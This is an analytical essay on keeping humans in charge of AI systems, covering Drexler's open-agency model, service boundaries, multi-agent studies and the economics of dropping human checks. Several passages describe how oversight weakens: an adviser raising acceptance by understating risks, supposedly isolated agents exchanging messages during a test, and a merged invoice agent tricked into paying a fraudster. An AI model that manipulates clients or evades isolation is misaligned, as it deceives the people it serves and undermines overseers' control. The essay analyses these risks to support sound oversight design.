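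### Who writes the menu

An executive who chooses from a list of plans depends on whoever wrote the list. Suppose an adviser writes it, the list always includes the option of changing nothing, and the executive picks the plan she values most. The adviser can then get her to accept any plan she prefers to changing nothing by leaving out everything she would like better.

Suppose an executive would value the company's present course at 40 and three possible plans at 45, 70 and 90. If the adviser offers only the first plan, she will accept it. She has understood the plan, compared it with the present course and chosen correctly between them, yet she has gained only 5 of a possible 50 points. She might also reject other sets of plans when none is worth more than 40. These refusals show that she can block bad plans, but she may never see the best ones, so the refusals are weaker evidence of control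 than they appear. This can happen without any hidden motive, since the adviser may have missed the better plans or learned from past data that executives seldom choose them.

Drexler's answer is to have several AI systems propose the options. In what he calls the open-agency model, people give goals as prompts to diverse generative models, which return diverse plans, and independent systems help to compare and evaluate them. He restates this position in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, and adds that the planning systems should compete to produce better options and sharper criticism, while humans choose with the help of AI that points out problems and trade-offs. The person who writes the prompt also shapes the options, so an executive who asks for plans that close no warehouse will get different ones.

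Competition helps because one adviser gains by finding the 90-point plan that another left out, but it helps less if they all tend to miss the same things. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* points out that Drexler was right to expect many AIs rather than one huge system, but that his report appeared before foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Three advisers adapted from one foundation model may well share its blind spots. Even so, disagreement between advisers helps someone who could not have written any of the plans. She can see that one expects a supplier to fail and another does not, and ask why.

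A footnote to *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes a small case of this arrangement. Drexler had written a series of articles, Claude identified and summarised their conceptual core, and Drexler then steered the revisions and edited the result. Claude proposed which of his ideas were central, and he could judge that proposal unusually well because he had written the articles. An executive who has relied on AI advice for ten years may not know her own company as well as Drexler knew his articles.

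### Advice made to be accepted

Drexler would also have developers train an adviser to maximise only *V*, the value of a plan if the client adopts it. If a rejected plan counts as worth nothing, an adviser optimised for results will instead maximise *p* × *V*, where *p* is the probability that the client adopts the plan.

If plan A is worth 100,000 euros and its chance of acceptance, *p*, is 40%, its expected result is 40,000 euros. Plan B is worth 70,000 euros and has a 90% chance, so its expected result is 63,000 euros. The adviser optimised for results recommends B. It could do even better by recommending A if it raised *p* above 63%, for example by understating the risks to the client. The other adviser recommends A and gains nothing from understating the risks, because its objective does not include *p*.

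This solves the problem inside one adviser but not in the market for advisers. Drexler himself warns that if developers' success depends on demand for their systems' output, competition will reward advice that appeals to clients, and that such advice "will often be harmful". He compares such advice to news stories that maximise attention and are often false. Suppose every developer trains for *V* alone, but executives renew their contracts with whichever adviser they find most agreeable. The surviving systems will have a high *p*, even though nobody trained for it.

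Clients can resist flattering advice if they can tell which advice worked. Anyone who uses an AI system to predict next week's sales can check it fifty times a year. A company that makes one major strategic decision a year has ten results after a decade, all affected by luck and the state of the economy. Strategic decisions are slow enough for a person to take part in, but that slowness also makes it hard for the person to tell sound advice from flattering advice. Drexler expects that effective countermeasures will need AI too. A critic with no stake in whether the plan goes ahead would help, but clients also choose their critics and may prefer a lenient one.

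This warning shows how human sign-off could become worthless more than it shows that sign-off will disappear. A company that sells agreeable advice wants the human to remain in charge because it competes for her approval.

### When a rival skips the choice

If the chief executive takes two days to choose a plan that the company will follow for a year, a rival that adopts whatever its adviser recommends can start two days sooner. The delay is about half a percent of the year, so even a slightly better choice would make up for it. Drexler has this situation in mind, and his argument works well there.

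If both companies revise their plans every week, the same two days take up 29% of the period. Strategy is slow partly because organisations need months to hire, build and sell, and AI may shorten these steps. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* predicts that it will, through faster design, development, production and deployment. If so, some decisions that Drexler counted as strategic in 2019 will have to be made as quickly as tactical ones. The executive could respond by approving broader strategies less often, but she would then know less about what she had approved.

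A rival that lets AI make decisions could gain bargaining power as well as speed. In a column for Gulf Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu contrasts "AI as adviser", where people receive recommendations and decide for themselves, with autonomous AI that acts for them. He favours the adviser, partly because people learn and find purpose through making decisions. But he also describes an advantage of autonomy that doesn't depend on better or faster judgement. A company can train a negotiating agent never to give way. If the other side knows this and has nobody else to trade with, it may have to accept a poor price. A human negotiator might still give way, even if an AI adviser recommended holding firm.

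With invented numbers, let a deal be worth 100 to two companies together. If both keep a human who can relent, they get 50 each. If one uses an unyielding agent, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. If both do, the deal collapses and each gets nothing. With K and D now standing for keeping and dropping the human negotiator,

*u*(D, K) = 90 > *u*(K, K) = 50, but *u*(K, D) = 10 > *u*(D, D) = 0.

So it is not an equilibrium for both companies to keep people in the negotiation, or for both to remove them. Acemoglu fears that agents would push every conflict to the brink of breakdown. Based on the numbers, though, some companies would probably keep people involved, because two unyielding agents do each other so much harm.

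Drexler could correctly reply that a person still approves the policy of never yielding, which makes this a fast response inside an approved strategy. But the policy works only if the other side believes that nobody will revise it during the talks. The executive has to give up the power to change her mind for at least that long, and the company gains because she does. Drexler's comparison of speed and quality leaves out this kind of gain. How common it is will depend on how often companies bargain with partners who have no one else to deal with.

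### When small decisions add up to a strategy

Drexler's distinction holds best for one-off decisions, such as buying a competitor or closing a warehouse. People can anticipate them and have time to compare options, and reasonable people disagree about what would count as success. A company can leave thousands of routine acts to agents and still have a person make these one-off decisions.

The argument holds less well where the strategy is only the sum of routine acts. In the invoice company, the agent makes 570 smaller payments a month without approval. Suppose it learns that small suppliers rarely charge interest on late payments, so it tends to pay them last. Each of these choices is tactical and saves a little money. After two years, many small suppliers have stopped dealing with the company, which now buys nearly everything from two large ones. A plan to do this would have gone to the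 chief executive, but nobody proposed one, and the finance manager could not see the pattern from his approvals because they covered only payments above 10,000 euros.

These payments then affect the next menu of options. The executive can choose freely between the two large suppliers, but relying on many small ones has become expensive. More acts can also come to count as tactical. As agents manage longer tasks, a company may delegate opening a sales office as a single job, although it once took managers a dozen decisions.

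Companies can guard against this by requiring human approval when a total passes a limit, as well as for single acts. The payment agent might have to stop when one supplier's share of purchases passes 25%, or when the average payment delay for small suppliers exceeds ten days. These checks interrupt little work because they are seldom triggered, and they let a person decide while the change is still reversible. They work only for totals the company thought to measure. In the supplier example, it would have needed to guess beforehand that a rule about payment dates could change which suppliers it buys from.

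## Whether boundaries between AI services survive general-purpose models

A company can keep every human gate and still give up the other half of a hybrid design, its division into bounded parts. The invoice company might merge its reader, reply assistant and payment agent into one system and still require the finance manager's approval. Whether companies will do this depends on the advantages and drawbacks of keeping the parts separate. Both have changed since 2019, because one general-purpose model can now do work that Drexler expected developers to build many specialised systems to do.

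### Ngo's dilemma

Keeping the parts separate has practical advantages. A small model that only reads invoices is cheaper to run than one that could also negotiate a contract. The company can test it on a thousand old invoices for which it knows the right answers, and can replace it without touching the connection to the bank. Separate parts can also check one another. If the invoice model gets one amount in 100 wrong, and a second system that compares amounts with purchase orders misses one error in 20, then one amount in 2,000 is wrong and goes undetected. This assumes that the two systems fail independently, and the check achieves nothing if the second system misses exactly the errors that the first one makes.

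In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo argues that developers who divide work among services face a dilemma. They will struggle to make a powerful service safe on its own, but if they keep the services weak, they will struggle to combine them into something that can compete with a unified agent. An invoice-reading service that only copies four fields is easy to test, but it fails on an invoice with a handwritten discount. One that can work out what the supplier meant by the discount is making a judgement about money, and old invoices are a poor test of that judgement.

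Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide into separate subtasks. His example is writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He also expects people to be bad at choosing the divisions. A general AI may well have parts, but he thinks parts and connections learned in training will outperform any that a person has specified or can understand. And if many services need the same abilities, such as understanding language, it is more efficient to build those abilities once, into a single system that can also learn new tasks quickly.

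Something also has to combine the services, and Ngo thinks that a service able to do this for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and a long time to carry out and monitor its plans. The service coordinating the company's bounded services would then be unbounded itself.

How much these objections matter depends on how much information has to cross each boundary. Ngo's essay would be hard to divide between services because nearly everything he understood about the subject affected nearly every sentence. The invoice reader passes the payment agent a supplier's name, an amount, a bank account and a due date, which is all the agent needs from an ordinary invoice.

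### One model for many services

The objection about shared abilities has held up best. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett revised the CAIS model to account for foundation models. He read Drexler as describing developers training a new model from scratch for each task, and he argued that this would be extremely wasteful now that they can adapt one large model to many tasks. In his hypothetical example, automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task. Automating one task costs $1 trillion either way, but automating ten costs $10 trillion separately and $1.009 trillion with the general model.

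Barnett still expected some specialisation, because general models cost more to run. Once developers have adapted a model for translation, they can compress it as far as possible while it still translates acceptably. He thought compression would make no sense for a chief executive's job, which would benefit too much from generality. If he is right, limits on ability will survive mainly in routine work and be weakest in the jobs with the most power.

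Barnett's revision also weakens the argument that parts can check one another, because an invoice reader and a checking system adapted from the same foundation model may share its blind spots. Separation may still help when one model does both jobs. One reader who discussed the revision had noticed that GPT-4 could recognise its own rule-breaking output in a fresh session that left out the original prompt. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a separate copy can avoid mistakes caused by the conversation, though not those caused by training.

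Drexler reassessed his own report in the same year. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but he acknowledged that a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He also conceded that general agents seemed easier to build than he had thought, and likely to appear. He nevertheless concluded that general ability makes specialised roles easier to create, since a developer can assign a role with a little extra training or a prompt. He still knew of no persuasive argument that one powerful, unified agent would be more valuable or safer than several agents with focused tasks.

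With this revision, Drexler keeps his services but limits them by how they are set up instead of by what they are able to do. A translation system of the kind he imagined in 2019 could only translate, while a language model used as a translator could do many other things if somebody set it up differently.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, gave another reason to think that intelligence and agency can stay separate. A person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, although the forklift has no aims. Similarly, Barak argued, a model trained to predict text can add intelligence to whichever person or agent uses it. Developers can turn the model into an agent with just a prompt or comparatively little further training. For GPT-3.5, he estimated that 99.9% of the computing went into text prediction. Because many agents can share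 one such model, he expected a world of many agents with competing aims rather than one dominant agent, though he did not claim that this would be safer.

The agent layer is no longer so thin. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, leading developers have shifted from scaling up text prediction to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning on top of it. Epoch AI, a research institute, thinks this further training probably let OpenAI build GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5 and still make it better at coding and search. In a more extreme case, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that the model's further training used more computing than its base model had needed for text prediction. These are the company's own figures, and computing is only a rough guide to where an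 ability comes from, but Barak's proportions clearly don't fit such a model.

Further training can also produce specialised models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, from Kimi K2.5, an openly available general model, and used 85% of the total computing for additional training. Composer 2.5 scored 69.3% on a benchmark of command-line tasks, against 69.4% for Anthropic's general model Opus 4.7 and 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third among coding agents and second on cost per task. This supports Barnett's view that running costs will keep specialised models in use. But Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to pursue a goal through hundreds of tool calls. It is specialised in subject but still a fairly unrestricted agent, so specialised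 models could survive even if bounded services do not.

### Permissions in place of missing abilities

Coding tools show how developers draw boundaries when one model can fill every role. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can create sub-agents that do part of a job and return only the result. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each sub-agent has its own instructions, tools, permissions and context window (the text a model can take into account at one time). Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a sub-agent as an isolated instance of Claude, so the sub-agents can all be copies of one general model that differ in what they are allowed to see and do. Anthropic gives the example of a document reviewer that can read and search files but has no tool for changing them. Developers can also run an agent in a sandbox, a closed computing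 environment that limits the files and networks it can reach.

Some of these divisions exist for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's earlier list of benefits starts with keeping clutter out of the main conversation, though it also includes restricting powerful tools to certain sub-agents. A company that divides work only to avoid clutter has no reason to continue once its model handles long contexts well. A company that wants to restrict a powerful tool may have more reason to do so as its model improves, because a more capable agent can do more with the tool.

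The company can stop the invoice reader from paying anyone in two ways. It can use a narrow model that can only find four fields on a scanned page. This model could not plan or issue a payment even if it were connected to the bank, so a developer who wanted a payment agent would have to collect new data and train what is effectively a new model. Alternatively, the company can use a general model, tell it to extract the four fields and give it no access to the bank. The same model already makes payments in another role, so an administrator could turn the reader into a payment agent just by adding a tool to its list.

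A boundary between AI services is easier to remove when it depends on permissions than when one service lacks an ability. Adding the ability means buying or training a new model, which takes a budget and usually a decision by several people, any of whom might ask whether a service meant for reading documents should be able to pay suppliers. One employee can change a permission to clear a backlog. Someone can reverse that change just as easily, but only if they notice it.

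Permissions can also fail without anyone deciding to remove them. An administrator may configure them wrongly, or agents may find a way round them, as supposedly isolated OpenAI agents did when they exchanged messages during a test in July 2026. If a model lacks an ability, it cannot misuse that ability even when a barrier fails.

A model that can only read invoices is safer than a general-purpose model but less useful. It will fail on unfamiliar layouts and will not notice that an invoice for "consulting, as agreed" looks odd from a supplier of cardboard boxes. A company that wants a general model's judgement can make the model's permissions harder to change by putting someone other than the administrator in charge of them. If the bank accepts instructions only from a program that the company's auditors control, the administrator cannot connect the model to the bank without the auditors.

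### Whether dividing a task improves the result

Companies would have their own reason to keep AI services separate if several agents did better work than one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, across 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. In one kind of team, agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the others, agents reported to a coordinator, discussed the task as equals, or did some of both. Every arrangement used the same tools and prompts, and each team as a whole had the same step limit as the single agent.

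The table shows the single agent's average success rate and the range of relative changes across the four kinds of team.

| Type of task | Single agent | Change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
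| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can combine their findings. In the planning tasks, by contrast, each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to different agents and used much of its budget on messages, although only the crafting agent's work was necessary. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but individual results included very large gains and losses.

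Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. If this pattern holds, better models will weaken the case for teams on any given task. But companies also give better models harder work, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time. The pattern is also inexact, since teams gained almost nothing on command-line tasks even though the single agent succeeded on well under 45% of them. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. On software repair, for example, the best kind of team solved the equivalent of about two fewer tasks out of 160 than the single agent.

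The large gain in financial analysis may come partly from extra computing. Teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) as single agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and teams the same limit on tokens for thinking, and the single agent matched or beat the teams on questions that require several linked facts. They argue that passing information between agents can lose some of it but can't create any, so a single agent that used its context perfectly would have the advantage. They expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its context poorly, which fits Anthropic's advice to use a sub-agent when a side task would flood the main conversation.

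A team also makes several attempts at a problem, which helps even if the agents never communicate. *PACE*, a preprint (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), re-examined nine published studies to separate this benefit from the benefits of working together. In 123 comparisons, a team had beaten a single answer from one model, but 53 of those advantages disappeared when the model could answer several times and take a vote. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers without discussion 74.7%.

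Discussion can do harm because agents talk one another out of correct answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simple model of this, *p* is the share of agents that are right before a round of discussion, *q* is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during it, and *s* is the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The expected change in the share that is right is

(1 − *p*)*q* − *ps*,

which is negative whenever *p* > *q*/(*q* + *s*). With invented values of *q* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.1, the threshold is 75%. Agents that start at 60% gain six percentage points from a round, and agents that start at 80% lose two. So discussion becomes less useful as models improve, unless better models are also harder to talk out of a right answer.

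These results are evidence against letting agents discuss their answers more than against keeping the agents separate. The five answers in a vote come from separate attempts with no contact, so a mistake in one cannot spread to the others. But something has to compare the answers. In Kim and colleagues' test, teams whose agents worked alone did worst on five of the six benchmarks, and the program combined those agents' answers without a vote or a cross-check.

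Separation has a further cost when each part sees different evidence. Let *Y* be the right answer, *S* the evidence that all the agents share, *X* the evidence that only some of them have, and *M* their messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that

I(*Y*; *M* | *S*) ≤ I(*Y*; *X* | *S*),

where I measures how much the messages or the private evidence reveal about the answer to someone who already has *S*. Communication can therefore add information only if some agents hold evidence that others lack. Service boundaries deliberately create this situation, since the invoice reader sees pages that the payment agent does not. The agents must then pass on whatever matters, and they may do it badly. In an experiment with one model, agents that each held part of the evidence debated questions with four possible answers and did worse than random guessing.

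All these experiments compare ways of dividing the thinking, and Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools, so the results don't measure what a company loses by restricting an agent's actions. A company can let one agent think through a whole case and still send that agent's bank instructions through a separate program that rejects some of them. This avoids the losses on the Minecraft tasks, because one agent still does all the planning.

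### Merging the invoice system

Suppose a supplier emails the invoice company to say that an invoice for 14,200 euros should have been for 12,400, and asks for payment into a new account. If the system has three separate parts, the assistant drafts a reply, but the payment agent still has the old amount. A clerk has to notice the problem and get the record corrected. A merged system could connect the email to the invoice, correct both details and pay on time. Ngo's objection applies because the right action depends on information from several places, and a handover of four fields leaves out most of that information.

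The email might also come from a fraudster. In the divided system, the payment agent cannot edit account numbers, and the parts that read outside text have no connection to the bank. The merged system can read the email, change the supplier's record and send the money. The finance manager still has to approve the payment because it exceeds 10,000 euros, but she sees the new account number in the supplier's record and has no reason to doubt it. Her approval is therefore a weaker check than it was before the merger, even though the procedure is the same.

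Testing also becomes harder. The company could test the old reader on a thousand invoices, but the merged system's treatment of an invoice may depend on any email it has read. If a developer changes the instructions to make replies friendlier, the company has to check that the system has not also become more likely to pay invoices early.

The company could instead merge the reading, the correspondence and the planning, and keep one boundary around the bank. A single agent would see everything and propose each payment, while a small separate program would pay only into accounts already on file. For a new account, a clerk would first phone the supplier on a number the company already had. If 40 of the month's 600 payments depend on something in an email, and three of those involve a new account, the merged agent can handle the other 37 without waiting for the clerk. The remaining boundary delays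 three payments a month, so the company would gain little by removing it. An administrator might still remove it after a supplier complains about one of the three, especially if nobody remembers why the rule exists.

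## What a human check costs and when dropping it pays

Some human checks, like the phone call about new bank accounts, delay very little work. Others take up a large share of a job's time, and that share grows as machines get faster. Gwern's premise that a human step limits the speed of the whole process is a case of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

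### The speed argument

Suppose a job takes 90 minutes of machine work and 10 minutes of human checking. If the machine becomes *s* times faster, the job takes 90/*s* + 10 minutes with the check and 90/*s* without it. Dropping the check therefore speeds up the job by a factor of

(90/*s* + 10) ÷ (90/*s*) = 1 + *s*/9.

| Machine speed | With the check | Without it | Speed-up from dropping it |
|---|---|---|---|
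| Today's | 100 minutes | 90 minutes | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 minutes | 0.9 minutes | 12 times |

The more capable the machine becomes, the more a company gains by removing the human check. If the company keeps the check, the job can never become more than ten times faster than it is today, however good the machine gets.

However, dropping the check saves ten minutes in every row. The ratio matters when each job has to wait for the one before it, as when an agent tests one version of a program and uses the result to write the next. In an eight-hour day, the fastest machine could complete 44 such rounds with the check and 533 without it.

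If the jobs are independent, the agent can start the next one while a person checks the last, so the limit is the number of people available to check. Today one person can check the work of nine agents. At ten times today's machine speed, one person can't quite keep up with a single agent, and at a hundred times, each agent needs about eleven people. The company can hire them, and at $100 an hour the check still costs about $17 a job. But if the machine work has become nearly free, that may be most of the job's cost.

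This calculation assumes that people check every job and never get faster at it. If better software cuts the check from ten minutes to one while the machine becomes a hundred times faster, dropping the check speeds up the job by a factor of only 2.1. The pressure to remove people therefore depends on how much faster the machine improves than the checking does.

### When a check is worth its cost

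Speed is only half of the decision, since the company also has to consider what the check prevents. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that the person catches, *L* the loss that the decision-maker bears when one gets through, and *c* the cost of a check. The check is worth keeping if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one in 1,000 of an agent's actions is harmful, and each harmful action that gets through costs the firm $10,000. A human reviewer catches half of them, and each check takes 30 seconds at $100 an hour. A check then prevents $5 of loss on average and costs $0.83. If a better agent takes harmful actions a tenth as often, the check prevents only $0.50 of loss and no longer pays for itself.

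The firm has the same reason to drop the check if errors stay as common as before but it bears only a tenth of the loss. In that case, however, the harm is as large as before, and others bear most of it.

The loss also varies from one action to the next, which is why companies often require approval only above a certain amount. Under the same rule, a check is worth making when the possible loss exceeds *c*/(*p* × *d*). The finance manager of the invoice company spends four minutes checking a payment, which costs 6.67 euros at 100 euros an hour. With the same *p* and *d*, and with the whole payment at risk, she should check payments above about 13,300 euros. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, that limit rises to about 133,000 euros. She would then check far fewer payments, but she would stop checking only if the company never made a payment that large. The company may also trust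 a better agent with bigger decisions. If the agent errs a tenth as often on contracts ten times as large, a check is worth as much as before.

The rule leaves out delay and other costs and benefits that can reverse its result. If a payment waits two hours in the manager's queue and each hour of waiting costs $20, the check costs about $41 instead of $0.83. The cost also rises when she blocks correct payments by mistake.

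Failures can also happen together. A software update might make the agent misread every invoice from one supplier and send thirty wrong payments in a morning. A firm that could absorb one such loss might not survive thirty. A human check is then worth more than the rule implies, because a person who catches one error can stop the rest. Even if she looks at only one payment in ten and catches half of the errors she sees, she has a 79% chance of finding at least one of the thirty, though some of the money may already be gone.

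The rule is least reliable for catastrophes, because a firm can't lose more than it owns. Suppose one action in 50 million would cause $5 billion of harm, and a human check would catch half of such actions. Each check then prevents $50 of expected harm. But a firm worth $50 million can lose only 1% of the $5 billion, so the check is worth only $0.50 to the firm. The firm therefore has a financial reason to drop the check, even though its value to everyone else is sixty times what it costs. No firm could estimate a one-in-50-million risk from its own records either.

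### A company that doubled its output of code

Software companies have met this problem earlier than most because agents can write code much faster than colleagues can read it. A colleague usually reviews a programmer's proposed change (a "pull request") before it joins the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this process at a mid-sized business software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

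The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, although He and colleagues' more cautious estimate of AI's own contribution is a 1.46-fold increase. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
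|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Human work increased even though the share of pull requests that people reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 afterwards. On that scale, the number that a person reviewed rose from 89 to roughly 210, and the number that drew a written comment rose from 39 to about 65. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

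Reviewers did not get faster. Before the surge, nine in ten of the pull requests that received a written comment were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish nine in ten peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because AI reviewers and automatic approval replaced human review for more of the work. We would expect this from Amdahl's law when a company wants more speed but can't make its reviewers faster.

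It is harder to tell whether dropping those reviews was worthwhile. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps those reviews had caught few serious errors, or the AI reviewers now catch them. Any damage may also take longer to appear. He and colleagues rule out only a sudden drop in quality, since their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that is becoming hard to maintain. Reviewing also teaches people how their colleagues' code works, a benefit the break-even rule leaves out. The study covers one company, which set no limit on its spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat its gains as an upper bound.

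The pressure on reviewers came from an internal target, not directly from a rival. The target counted merged pull requests and gave no credit for careful reviews.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between people who see human review as the bottleneck and people who want humans accountable at every step. The software company StrongDM takes the first view to its extreme and instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." In online discussions of the idea, some developers say humans should still decide what gets merged, and others would keep human review for selected concerns.

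### Where the checkers come from

The break-even rule treats the skill and price of the checker as fixed. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that automation changes both. In their model, the cost of having a person verify a task is

*w* × *t* ÷ *S*,

where *w* is the expert's wage, *t* is the time until the world reveals whether the task was done properly, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns of some errors in milliseconds and an investor may wait years, so investments cost far more to verify. Waiting counts as a cost because the verifier stays responsible until the result is known.

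A firm in the model uses an agent when that costs less than a human's wage. It has a person verify the work only when verification costs less than a set budget, *B*. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what the economists call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms deploy agents without an adequate check. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become worth automating, but no comparable trend improves people's ability to check the work.

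Catalini and colleagues call the present arrangement, with humans in the loop, "dynamically unstable". They mean that using agents gradually destroys, in two ways, the conditions that make human checks worthwhile, not that a firm would gain by dropping its checks today.

The first they call the "missing junior loop". People become experts partly by doing routine work, which agents are taking over. In the simplified model, experience settles at

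*S* = (*T* + *P*) ÷ *δ*,

where *T* is the time people spend on work that agents could learn to do, *P* is the time they spend on simulated practice, and *δ* is the rate at which experience fades. With made-up values of *T* = 0.6, *P* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.1, experience settles at 7. If agents take over most of the routine work and *T* falls to 0.2, it settles at 3, and every check costs 2.3 times as much. A firm that could afford to verify work whose results appear within seven months can now go only as far as three. To prevent this, people would have to practise five times as much as before.

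The other mechanism is the "codifier's curse". The company can train its agent on the finance manager's corrections, so each correction reduces the need for her to make more. Experts could refuse to provide such data, but the company can usually pay someone else to provide it.

In the break-even rule, the codifier's curse lowers *p*, while the missing junior loop raises *c* and probably lowers *d*. All three changes favour dropping the check, but only the fall in *p* means that the agent has improved. An inexperienced checker makes the check less useful without making the agent safer.

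How credible this is depends on the model's assumptions, which take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing as given. In a real economy, a shortage of good checkers would raise their pay and encourage more people to train, and a series of expensive failures would lead firms to spend more on verification. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that wages and budgets would change but do not calculate by how much. They cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the missing junior loop, but it doesn't yet show that senior staff have become worse at checking.

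One of the paper's extensions also conflicts with its main argument. The extension assumes that an expert's wage rises more than in proportion to experience. If doubling experience multiplies the wage by 2.8 and halves the time a check takes, a check by the more experienced person costs 1.4 times as much. Checks would therefore get cheaper in an economy that lost experience, whereas the missing junior loop makes them more expensive. The economists could answer that scarcity would push up the remaining experts' wages. That is plausible, but their model can't show it because it doesn't solve for wages.

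They also identify three forces that could stop the decline:

- *Observability* means tools that condense what an agent did into something an expert can judge quickly.
- *Accelerated mastery* means using AI to give people realistic practice, as a substitute for the junior work they no longer do.
- *Graceful degradation* means designing agents to fall back on safe behaviour when oversight fails.

Observability makes checks easier, and accelerated mastery makes people better at them, so both help keep human checks in place. Graceful degradation, by contrast, reduces the damage from an unchecked error, which makes checking less valuable. If it succeeded, it would make full autonomy safer and give firms less reason to keep people involved.

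Catalini and colleagues predict a "sandwich" in which humans set the aim, machines do the work, and humans verify the result and answer for it. Experts would stay where failure is expensive for the firm, but they would check only samples because they could not check everything. The economists are wary of the AI reviewers that the software company in He and colleagues' study adopted, because shared blind spots could leave a firm believing it has verified far more than it has. Their argument is therefore strong against checking every action, but weaker against requiring human approval for a few decisions where failure would be expensive.

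### The gain to a whole economy

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much a whole economy might give up by keeping AI as a tool. He compared a "Tool World", where AI only makes human workers and researchers more productive, with an "Agent World", where AI can replace them and people can make as many copies as they need. He simulated growth from 2025 to 2045 many times, varying the uncertain quantities.

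On average, Agent World grew 3.8 percentage points faster per year. The median difference was 2.6 points, and by 2045 its economy was about 3.6 times larger. A steady lead of 2.6 points would make an economy only about 1.7 times larger after twenty years, so the 3.6 figure is probably due in large part to a minority of runs with explosive growth, some of which put Agent World several orders of magnitude ahead.

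Sytsma assumes that developers have solved safety and alignment and that the transition has no major costs, so he presents the results as an upper bound. The number of people limits growth in Tool World by definition, so he finds it unsurprising that Agent World usually wins. Agent World still loses in about 2% of the runs, when its agents are inefficient and short of computing power.

Neither Tool World nor Agent World is a hybrid. The report's most relevant finding is that the largest gains, of 25 percentage points or more by 2045, appear when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and that partial integration brings much less. A hybrid's gains would depend on how much time people spend on approvals. If a person has to approve every experiment, the supply of people limits research much as it does in Tool World, but if people approve a research programme once a year and agents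 do the rest, a hybrid could come close to Agent World.

Sytsma also calculates that giving up Agent World until 2045 would make sense only if it brought other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. This estimate is for doing without autonomous agents altogether, not for keeping a particular gate, but a loss that large might make governments reluctant to restrict agents. A company deciding about its own gate would receive only a tiny part of the growth from agents, and is more likely to look at its own costs and its rivals' prices.

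### Keeping a check that rivals have dropped

In *From Augmentation to Reconstruction*, Microsoft researchers Rothschild, Hofman and colleagues (2026) argue that competition will decide whether hybrid designs last. They describe a stage in which AI does many of the tasks in a workflow but people keep the old forms, queues and approvals, and they call this stage "stable only in the absence of competitive pressure". Factories gained little from electricity when they only replaced steam engines with motors, and much more once they rearranged the whole building. Similarly, the researchers expect a new company with no old systems to rebuild its work around agents and force its competitors to follow.

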